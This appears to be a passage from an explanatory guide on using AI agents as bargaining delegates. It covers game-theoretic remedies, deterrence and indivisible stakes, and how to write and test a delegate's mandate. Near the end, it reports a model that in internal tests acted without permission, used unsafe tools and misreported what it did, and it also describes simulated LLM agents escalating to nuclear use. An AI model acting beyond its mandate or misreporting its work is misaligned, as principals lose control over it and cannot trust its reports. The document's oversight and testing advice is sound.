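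Unlike a policy of never giving in, surrogate goals don't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist them. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

### Getting an agent to take a harmless threat seriously

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the agent was as likely to give in to one as to the other. They compared four methods:

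- *Prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model to respond to the substitute threat as it had responded to the original.
- *Three-step prompting* split the work between separate conversations with the model. The first checked for a substitute threat, the second translated it into the ordinary threat, and the third responded to the translation.
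- *Three-step prompting with a trained translator* also fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

The separate conversations matter because a model may refuse to give in to a threat if its conversation shows that the threat is harmless. A loyal agent has good grounds to refuse, since carrying out the threat wouldn't hurt its principal. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only the ordinary threat.

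Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method were about equally good at making the agent respond to the two threats in the same way, and both did much better than simple prompting. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Simple prompting and fine-tuning sometimes changed the model's behaviour considerably in other situations. A surrogate goal could do harm in those situations if, for instance, the agent began spending its principal's resources to stop strangers from burning money.

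These results show that a developer can give an agent roughly the right reactions when it can only give in or refuse, but not that a real opponent would believe the agent will react that way. The fine-tuning experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

A principal also has reason to cheat. Suppose a clash leaves each side with 0.3, but B's delegate still makes the high demand only 25 percent of the time. If A secretly tells its own delegate to demand 0.6 every time, A averages 0.525 instead of 0.4875, and B's average falls to 0.375. If both principals do this, their delegates clash every time and each side gets 0.3. The arrangement therefore works only if each principal can check the other's delegate and knows that nobody will change it afterwards.

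### Improvements that don't depend on predicting the game

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have played the original game.

Safety in this sense matters because the two sides may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. If A thinks B will give way, A expects to get 0.6 and will turn down an even split. B may be just as confident that A will give way, and each has reason to exaggerate its confidence. But A and B can both accept an agreement that improves the outcome for every pair of demands, without settling who would have won.

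Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how two players could do this in a version of chicken. If neither player swerves, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A player can also concede completely, getting nothing and giving the other player 8. Nobody would choose to concede, because swerving is always better for that player, but conceding produces the largest total payoff.

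The players first commit to using a token game. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve" in private, and the two notes determine what they will actually do:

| What the notes show | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | How they get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each, on average | A lottery has them crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve |
| Only one dares | 5 for the darer, 1 for the other | 5 and 3 | They use the full concession and divide the 8 |
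| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each | They use the full concession and divide the 8 equally |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change doesn't affect which gambles a player prefers, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whatever they write, neither does worse than in the original game, and in most cases both do better. The agreement leaves some risk of a crash because removing that risk entirely would make daring more attractive.

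This exact method can't help with the demands of 0.4 and 0.6. Every outcome except the clash already divides the whole stake between the two sides, so improving any of those outcomes for one side would hurt the other. If they improve only the clash, they change the incentives, as the agreement on damage did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this obstacle for two-player games.

They also describe a way around it, a contract with an outsider. In the example, A and B could agree that if both demand 0.6, they will keep 0.1 each and give the other 0.8 to an investor instead of fighting. The investor expects this to happen 6.25 percent of the time, so it would pay up to 0.05 for the contract. If it pays the full amount in advance, A and B each get an extra 0.025 whatever they demand. Their incentives don't change, and each averages 0.5 without ever fighting.

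The outside investor faces a different risk because A and B could secretly agree never to make the high demand at the same time. They would then keep the advance payment, and the investor would get nothing back. The three parties would also need an enforceable contract, which is easier to arrange for a commercial dispute than for a war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes another approach, renegotiation. The two sides' programs first work out what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both. The difficulty is again to keep delegates from demanding more at the start because they expect a wasteful result to be replaced. Clifton describes safe Pareto improvements as a failsafe for incompatible commitments, but notes that the original version relies on strong abilities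 to commit and disclose.

### The case for a frightening threat

A harsher clash should discourage high demands, just as a milder one can encourage them. Suppose a clash costs each side as much as the whole stake is worth, so its payoff is −1. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that a given side demands 0.6 falls below 7 percent. The two sides clash in about 0.4 percent of cases and average 0.493 each, better than the original 0.475. This is the basic argument for deterrence, that a terrible threat may never have to be carried out.

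The argument assumes that both sides respond to the danger and that no fight starts by accident. If the delegates kept demanding 0.6 a quarter of the time, each side would average only 0.406. If they did become more cautious, accidental clashes in about 1.6 percent of disputes would still cancel the benefit.

The case for deterrence is strongest for threats to retaliate against an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that states with nuclear weapons are less likely to go to war and that crises involving them more often end without violence, though other scholars dispute the methods used. Scholars agree much less about whether nuclear threats can force another state to give something up. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that such threats mostly fail because their targets don't believe them.

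The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was designed for retaliation. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The system was only partly automated, because the officer still made the final decision. Such a system can reduce an enemy's temptation to strike first, because killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation.

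Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own because newer weapons leave so little time to respond. The main objection is the risk of a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error and didn't pass it on. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, might also hack an automated system.

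### Whether people believe an automated threat

A fully automated system would go further than Perimeter by launching without a final human decision. In theory, this makes a threat more believable, because the machine launches when its conditions are met, even if a leader would have had second thoughts. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. They surveyed about 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

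Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, the warning didn't mention nuclear weapons. In another, he threatened to order a nuclear launch himself. In a third, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether they would support defying it.

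In the first public survey, automating the threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with a threat that Putin controlled. The share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from about 11 to 20 percent. But the wording emphasised that a computer would make the final decision. When the second survey left this out, people still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

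The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If so, automation could make a threat more effective without making a launch seem more likely.

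The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the MPs saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they warn that these results could tempt states to build them.

The surveys measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, and an MP who answers a questionnaire isn't responsible for the consequences. The scenario also removed much of the difficulty of making the threat credible, since participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders and that the automated system was on. A real threatener would have to prove both to an opponent without making the system easier to sabotage.

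### What language models do with threats

Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, discussed in the fourth step, also provide evidence about threats between AI agents. Each pair of the three models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

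Threats rarely made the other side retreat. The opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after an action at the nuclear level, which could be anything from a warning to an attack, and only 18 percent of the time after actual nuclear use. The few successes came when the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, which Payne describes as the highest mutual credibility of any pairing. The game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, among the fastest in the tournament. He calls this a "credibility trap", in which both sides believe each other's threats and respond by escalating.

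The other games between copies of the same model don't support a general rule about credibility and escalation. The two GPT-5.2 agents also found each other highly credible, but they played for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The two Gemini agents had low credibility and reached the nuclear part of the scale on the first turn. With only one game for each model, differences between the models or the scenarios could easily explain the results. The effect of credibility also depends on what opponents expect an agent to do. GPT-5.2's opponents often believed it would show restraint, which encouraged them to escalate.

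The rules also made escalation attractive. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. An agent that gave way therefore lost territory, as it would in many crises, but it couldn't offer a compromise that left both sides better off. It also couldn't bind itself to do what it announced, so the games tested reputation and bluffing more than threats that can't be withdrawn. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for strong statistical conclusions, and the companies have since released newer models.

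The two studies only partly test the argument for deterrence. The surveys suggest that automated threats might make some politicians more cautious, but the models in the simulation usually responded to threats by escalating further. Neither study compared a world with secure retaliation to one without it, so neither shows how many attacks such threats prevent.

Payne's games did include accidents, which are central to Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. When an agent chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent risk that the simulation would replace that action with a more extreme one. Only that agent was told about the replacement. GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear war this way, once after choosing a final warning and once after choosing more limited strikes.

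## Stakes that cannot be divided

Delegates can bargain over shares of a stake only if it can be divided. Two firms that claim the same trademark, or two princes who claim the same throne, can't settle by splitting it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys 20 percent of the stake's value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the stake's original value to each side, so whichever side would get nothing in a settlement would rather fight.

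Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, partly because one side can usually pay the other. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In the trademark case, A could keep the mark and pay B half of what it is worth, which leaves each side with 0.5.

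The sides could also take turns. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated every few years. Fearon assumes that nobody thought of this, since alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He also thinks nationalism helped make territory harder to trade in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than it had been before. In both cases the obstacle was domestic politics, so an AI delegate that quickly thought of alternating kings still couldn't make a country accept them.

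### A fair draw and a bad loser

Powell argues that a peaceful option exists even when the sides can't pay each other or take turns. A war over an indivisible object is already a lottery, in which each side has some chance of winning and both suffer losses from fighting. They could draw lots with the same odds and avoid those losses. If the odds are even and fighting would lose each side 0.1, the draw is worth 0.5 to each side and fighting is worth 0.4.

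The argument also covers the gamblers in the opening example. They preferred fighting, which was worth 0.3 to each, to an even split, but a fair draw for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each and so is better for both than fighting. Powell concludes that rational parties fight for two basic reasons, information problems and commitment problems, and that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem.

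Indivisible stakes are a commitment problem because the loser of a draw has nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting. If both sides expect the loser to fight, the draw achieves nothing. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. For the draw to hold, the loser must forfeit at least 0.4 by refusing the result, perhaps through a deposit like those in the fifth step. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, A would need to deposit 0.64 and B 0.16. The stronger side has to risk more, and a deposit holder would also find it harder to resist.

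A consolation payment makes the draw much easier to enforce. If the winner pays the loser 0.3, the loser gains only 0.1 by fighting, so a deposit of 0.1 is enough. If the winner pays 0.4, the sides need no deposit. Each side still expects 0.5 before the draw.

Taking turns can also work without a deposit if both sides are patient, because each side averages about 0.5, while refusing to hand over the object starts a fight worth only 0.4. But if holding the object raises the holder's chance of winning above 62.5 percent, the holder does better by keeping it and fighting. This is the commitment problem from the fourth step, in which a concession makes the other side stronger.

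Treating indivisibility as a commitment problem suggests a different remedy, which is to make agreements enforceable. Two firms under the same courts can sign an arbitration agreement, so a dispute over a trademark that can't be split should rarely lead to a long lawsuit. Two states can't rely on a court to enforce such an agreement, so Powell's argument identifies their difficulty but doesn't remove it.

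Powell also assumes that the sides agree on the odds of winning. If both are overconfident, they may reject a fair draw for the same reason they would reject an even split.

### Holy places and homelands

Powell's reply works well for a trademark but less well for a holy site, because believers may care a great deal about how the matter is decided. The payoffs in Powell's model depend only on who ends up with the object and how much fighting destroys. If staking a holy site on a coin toss feels to each side like a loss of more than 0.1, the coin toss is worth less than 0.4 and both would rather fight, even if someone could enforce the result.

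In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) examines disputes over holy places, including Jerusalem and Ayodhya, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. He argues in *holy places*, a summary of his research, that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. He thinks religious groups can share only small folk sites, where sharing matters least. But he also describes more successful compromises, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. He thinks the hostage crisis at Mecca shows why it is important to work with religious authorities who can interpret the rules about violence at a holy site.

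*Managing Contested Holy Sites* reports that a very senior cleric in Jerusalem gave Dumper the opposite advice: "keep the clerics out of it". Dumper's article reviews a book by Yuval Jobani and Nahshon Perez that sets out five ways to govern a disputed site: leave it alone, divide it, favour one group, keep the existing arrangements, or close it. Dumper finds these models thought-provoking but unconvincing. Still, the list suggests that a site nobody can split may have more than two possible settlements, and each extra option makes it more likely that one will suit both sides better than fighting.

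Other scholars think people make a stake indivisible by the way they argue about it. In *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, Goddard says that negotiators choose their justifications for tactical reasons, but that these can have unintended effects. Some justifications help each side see the other's claim as legitimate. Others appeal to one group of supporters and lock negotiators into positions where they can't recognise any rival claim. Goddard applies this to Ulster and argues that its indivisibility was not inevitable.

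Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the territory it occupies and the state sees that territory as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds. Toft has also argued that a stake people have made indivisible can be as hard to divide as one that is indivisible by nature, unless someone can show that the beliefs behind it are easy to change.

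The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, thinks sacred land is often easier to divide than shrines and sacred objects, which he accepts are generally indivisible. Sacred land is usually an abstract idea that may bear little resemblance to the territory on a map, so people can keep the idea whole while negotiating over the ground. He notes that Israeli governments had proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, yet Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled the Israeli settlements there in 2005.

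The statistical evidence supports part of each view. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, analysed 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. Claims that rested heavily on identity, history or sacred sites led to significantly more military disputes and wars. Hensel and Mitchell were surprised to find that states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over such territory. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that these stakes allow no compromise, although the sample does not include Jerusalem, Kashmir or Ayodhya.

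### When an offer of money backfires

*Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as infinitely or transcendently important, which rules out comparing it with other goods or trading it for them. A sacred value need not be religious. Human life, rights and national flags can all be sacred in this sense.

Side payments, the most practical of Fearon's remedies, may make disputes over such values worse. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Israeli and Palestinian participants in which material incentives to compromise on a sacred issue increased violent opposition to the compromise. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. *What Sustains Wars*, drawing on later studies of committed fighters, warns that attempts to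 buy them off could backfire and that businesslike negotiation would probably fail.

Eswaran (2021) reports that in experiments by Ginges and colleagues, even uncompromising Israelis would consider trade-offs if Palestinians acknowledged Israel's right to exist. Uncompromising Palestinians likewise softened their attitudes if Israelis apologised for the displacement of Palestinians in the 1948 war.

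A delegate that treats every term as tradable could therefore provoke a fight with an offer that looks generous. It may also convey symbolic concessions poorly. An apology seems to matter because it is hard for the people who make it, so one that a program wrote and sent might count for very little unless the principal also made it in person. The experiments with Israelis and Palestinians involved human adversaries and do not appear to have measured this.

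### Trades across many issues

Where money or other terms are acceptable, delegates could help by searching for packages. Suppose two firms dispute a trademark and also a delivery schedule, and each firm divides 100 points between the two according to how much it cares:

| | Trademark | Delivery schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A's points | 70 | 30 |
| B's points | 40 | 60 |

If the firms fight over both issues at even odds and lose 20 percent of the value in the process, each can expect 40 points. A single coin toss for both issues is worth 50 to each. If A takes the trademark and B sets the schedule, A gets 70 and B gets 60. Neither firm would then gain by fighting, so this package needs no deposit, unlike the coin toss. The reverse package would give A 30 and B 40, and A would rather fight. The delegates therefore have to work out which issue matters more to each firm, and each delegate has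 a reason to exaggerate how much its firm cares about the issue it plans to give up.

Real disputes could have dozens of issues, and an AI agent ought to handle them better than a human negotiator, who gets tired. Current agents don't seem to use this advantage well. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of language-model agents negotiated package deals. They agreed 96.2 percent of the time, in about six turns on average, but only 0.7 percent of the agreements were efficient, and the average deal wasted 20.5 percent of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6 percent of the deals didn't include it. A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have wasted 24.1 percent of the joint value and missed the shared preference about 75 percent of the time.

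Agents can understand what the other side wants and still bargain poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about their counterpart's preferences. The agents understood it accurately and early, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often conceded what the other side valued without getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents state what they wanted for each concession made their moves look more strategic but didn't make the final deals more efficient.

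*From Chats to Markets* (2026) found the same mixture of easy agreement and poor terms in commercial negotiations. Claude reached an efficient contract in 21.2 percent of cases, more often than any other model, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-5.4. But many of Claude's deals were lopsided, and only about 8 percent of either model's results were both efficient and fair. Negotiators can also hide a bad term in a package. For example, a buyer might offer the full asking price but slip in a right to refunds for a hundred years.

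A wasteful package is still a settlement, so these figures don't mean that delegates would start more fights. The risk of a fight is greater when one side has to give up the main prize, because that side must get enough from the other issues to prefer the deal to fighting. A neutral program might find better trades, as the mediator in the third step did.

If no package works, delegates can fall back on a random draw by adapting the coin toss from the fifth step to uneven odds. To give A an 80 percent chance, each delegate commits to a digit from 0 to 9 without seeing the other's, and A wins if the last digit of the sum is 7 or less.

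### Values that a delegate must never trade

A principal can also create an indivisible stake through the delegate's instructions. Suppose the owner of a family firm tells her delegate never to give up the founder's name. A rival offers to pay 60 percent of what the name is worth and to let the family keep using it on one product. If the owner had negotiated in person, she might have accepted after thinking it over and talking with her children. The delegate rejects the offer, and the firms end up in a lawsuit worth 40 percent of the name's value to her.

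People often say they will never trade something away and later find a way to compromise. Sosis notes that most people who talk of dying for their land don't act on it. He also cites the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's view that the most durable religious claims are vague about material things, while specific rules change more easily. Instructions to a delegate could remove this flexibility by turning a vague commitment into a fixed list of forbidden terms. If the Israeli government had given a delegate its declarations about Gaza as an unbreakable rule in 1972, the delegate would have had to reject what Israel did in 1993. A language model can work from a vaguer instruction, but its principal then has to trust its judgement about what the commitment requires.

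Some rules of this kind are worth having. A patient may not want a delegate to trade away her medical privacy at any price, and a delegate that puts a price on everything can be persuaded to give it up. How much harder such a rule makes it to reach a deal depends partly on what the other side refuses to trade. If only one delegate insists on keeping the founder's name, the other can ask for something else in return. If both insist on having it, no package of concessions will satisfy them, and they may have no authority to settle the matter by drawing lots.

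The risk grows quickly with the number of rules. Suppose two delegates bargain over ten issues, and each has orders to win one of them, chosen at random. Both must win the same issue 10 percent of the time. If each must win three, their orders overlap on at least one issue about 71 percent of the time. Principals might give their personalised delegates many such rules, since adding one takes a sentence and a principal may never learn which deals it prevented. Real rules would also cluster on the issues people care about most, which makes an overlap more likely.

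A principal may also call an ordinary interest sacred to get better terms. The rule then works like the demand of 0.6 that a delegate can't lower, with the same danger if the other side uses the same tactic. The other side can't easily tell a sincere rule from a tactical one, and the research on sacred values suggests that offering more money might settle the matter if the rule is tactical but make it worse if the rule is sincere.

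Researchers have not established how current agents handle such rules. The package experiments measured how well agents trade one issue for another, which is a different skill from protecting something the principal will not trade. An agent might keep to the rule, reinterpret it when a good offer arrives, or abandon it after enough pressure, and each would create a different problem for its principal.

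## Last step: write the mandate and test the delegate

The mandate sets out what the delegate may reveal, concede, promise and threaten, and when it must come back to its principal. Each of these powers can prevent one kind of breakdown and cause another. The principal also has to test whether the delegate keeps to its mandate under pressure from a good offer or a hard opponent.

### What to let the delegate reveal and concede

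Proof can prevent a fight over private information, but it can also expose a weak point or let the other side demand more. Disclosure is also hard to reverse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, considers AI agents that deal with each other across organisations. Once one organisation has sent data to another, it can't take the data back or control what the recipient's agent does with it. The report suggests giving the delegate placeholders instead of sensitive details. Separate software then fills in only the details that the recipient may see. This works for customer names or formulas, but not for the lowest price a principal would accept, because the delegate needs that figure to bargain.

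A sensible mandate lists which facts the delegate may state freely and which it may release only through an auditor or under a binding agreement. It should let the delegate stay silent about everything else but forbid it to lie. Agents bluff without being told to, and a settlement based on a lie may end up in court.

The delegate's power to concede determines how much of the bargaining range it can reach. If the mandate sets a minimum above what the principal would accept, the delegate will reject deals the principal would have wanted. Wide discretion lets it trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, but current agents often concede without getting anything in return.

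Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

Failed negotiations also rose, from 13 to 22 percent. When both sides knew each other's priorities, failures rose from 13 to 20 percent with a template that made them ask for something in return for each concession. Both increases could be due to chance, because each condition had only 100 negotiations. Agents with no information and no template failed 13 percent of the time in one experiment and 5 percent in the other, though the set-up appears to have been the same.

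The principal therefore still needs to tell the delegate what to ask for, even after telling it what the other side wants. The principal can put a value on each term so that ordinary software can calculate what a package is worth before the delegate offers it. The principal should also choose the opening price, because the final price in the car negotiations depended heavily on the first price proposed.

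### What to let it promise and threaten

A delegate that can make binding promises can solve a commitment problem, but it can also bind its principal to a mistake. The safest promises to allow are capped at a fixed amount and enforceable in court or through a deposit. A delegate shouldn't promise anything that its principal can't deliver, such as the future behaviour of another company in the same group.

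Threats need tighter limits. A delegate that can never respond to an attack may invite one, so the mandate can let it say what its principal would do anyway if talks failed, such as going to court. The mandate should not let the delegate bind itself to a demand, because the other side may have done the same.

Making threats only somewhat more believable can be worse than leaving them unbelievable. Clifton warns that such partial gains in credibility, in disclosure as well as commitment, can increase conflict. He says some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this, but he gives no figures.

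Suppose, for example, that a supplier's delegate threatens to stop deliveries unless a buyer pays $20,000. Stopping would cost the supplier $10,000. It would cost half of all buyers $100,000 each and the other half $30,000 each, and the supplier can't tell them apart. Buyers know how likely the delegate is to carry out the threat.

| Chance that the delegate follows through | Who pays | How often deliveries stop |
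|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody, so the supplier has no reason to threaten | Never |
| 50% | Only buyers who would lose $100,000 | 25% of cases |
| 90% | Every buyer | Never, unless a buyer misjudges |

If the delegate carries out its threat 50 percent of the time, a buyer who would lose $30,000 from a stoppage expects to lose only $15,000 by refusing. That buyer refuses, and half the time the delegate stops deliveries. The supplier still gains $7,500 on average by threatening everyone. At 90 percent, deliveries continue, but every buyer gives in to the threat and pays $20,000.

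Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" that would tell the people who supervise AI systems which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage, and perhaps which to prevent altogether in early systems. Its purpose would be to keep early systems from locking in a catastrophic commitment before anyone has thought it through, so it wouldn't have to solve every bargaining problem.

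Commitment races suggest some entries for the manual, which Clifton doesn't write. A supervisor should worry if a delegate argues that it must bind itself now because learning more would weaken its position. The supervisor could ask the delegate to work out what would happen if the other side had already bound itself, and to include a fallback in any commitment it proposes.

### When the delegate should ask

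Consultation prevents conflicts that the principal wouldn't have approved, and it also protects against ordinary mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of talks, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may then ship the servers, and the buyer can't cancel the deal on its own.

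Two agents can also agree on a word such as "deadline" while each company's systems define it differently. Neither side has hidden anything or broken a promise, so such disputes fall outside Fearon's causes, but they can still end in court. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before committing, and that the deal take effect only after a waiting period. The mandate should also require the delegate to check its authority again just before it signs.

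Frequent consultation causes delay, and a principal who gets fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Consultation makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as signing a large contract, carrying out a threat or ending talks.

### When the delegate exceeds its mandate

The other side can rely on a mandate only if the delegate keeps to it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done.

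Stricter training might not be a simple fix. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. Negotiators regularly face difficulties, so the persistence that makes a delegate useful may also lead it to exceed its limits.

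These tests covered one unreleased model, but they show why a rival shouldn't put much trust in a mandate never to cut off deliveries. If the delegate still has access to the delivery system, it might cut off deliveries anyway. If it then misreports what it did, its principal may not learn of the breach until the rival retaliates.

The principal can put the most important limits outside the model. A payment system can refuse any transfer above a cap, and a delegate without a password for the delivery system can't shut it down. The principal should also keep a record of the delegate's actions that the delegate can't edit. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes software that checks each message between two agents and sends back any that break the procedure's rules. Such a filter can catch a late offer, but it would have much more trouble catching a lie in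 ordinary prose.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

Instead of handing over the bargaining, a principal could use the same model for advice. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

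- An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 percent of the possible gains. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a coach and 0.6 for an adviser. Only the delegate's result was statistically significant, and it no longer was once Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The evidence is also weaker because the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

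People preferred to stay in control. When asked what help they would want in another game, 44 percent chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no help.

Zhu and colleagues think that people made the advice less effective by filtering it. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Only about 31 percent of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But accepted trades that began as the adviser's suggestions created almost as much value as the delegate's trades, an average of 3.20 compared with 3.29.

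The difference was larger for trades that people proposed without any AI, which averaged 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. The delegate's offers may have improved everyone's trading, or the better players may have chosen to act for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. The model took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left people less time to use the adviser or coach.

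The experiment is better evidence about the quality of deals than about conflict. Players accepted 48 percent of offers in the delegate games and 51 percent in the coach games, and a refusal didn't start a fight. A firm with thousands of small contracts can't review every offer, so a delegate may suit it. In a single large dispute, a person has days to read each offer and a mistake could lead to a trial, so an adviser is probably the better choice.

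Zhu and colleagues also suggest a compromise that they didn't test, a "veto window" in which the delegate's move takes effect unless a person stops it in time. Treating silence as consent seems reasonable for a price within agreed limits, but the delegate should need a person's explicit approval to make a threat or end talks.

### How to test a delegate

A tester should begin with disputes whose bargaining range is known. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. If each took all of the good it preferred, their combined score was 400. An even split looked fair but produced only 300.

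Much of their paper sets out a framework, but it also reports results for two small Llama models, with 30 negotiations in each condition. When the agents used a fixed message format, both models reached agreement every time, but the agreements captured only 76 to 84 percent of the possible value. A tester who only counted agreements would have missed most of the loss. Checking the messages made the results more consistent but had little effect on the average.

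The tester also has to check the scoring. When the agents could talk freely, the scoring software counted three of the smaller model's 30 negotiations as failures. Two of those three had ended in agreement, but the agents hadn't written the word "accept" where the software expected it.

In another of their experiments, agents bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, but the winning bid matched the bidder's true value in all 30 auctions with one model and in one of 30 with the other. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind an agent.

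Thirty trials are too few to detect rare failures. A delegate that fails 9 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of passing all 30. After 300 clean trials, a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, though only for disputes like those in the test.

The test cases should cover different causes of conflict, and each should include a payoff for fighting, which the price experiments lacked:

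| Test case | What a good delegate does |
|---|---|
| Both sides know the odds, and the range is wide | Settles |
| Every possible deal is worse than fighting for one side | Declines the deal and tells its principal |
| The other side may be tough or soft | Lowers its demand when a tough opponent becomes likely enough |
| The other side is about to grow stronger | Looks for enforceable terms, and asks before it starts a fight |
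| A forbidden term would produce a better deal | Keeps to the rule and reports the offer |

For each negotiation, the tester should record:

- *Agreement.* Count agreements separately for cases with and without a bargaining range.
- *Surplus lost.* Separate the losses from failed talks from those caused by poor terms.
- *False statements.* Compare what the delegate said with the facts it had, and have people check a sample of the scores.
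- *Threats.* Record how many the delegate made, how many worked and how many it carried out.
- *Breaches of mandate.* Take these from the system's own records, since a delegate may misreport its actions.

The tester should then vary the counterpart, the stakes and the time limit one at a time. Counterparts should include a copy of the delegate, models from other companies, and a scripted opponent that lies or refuses to move. When two firms can't test their delegates together, Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm simulate a range of plausible counterparts, though this depends on guesses about how other firms set up their agents.

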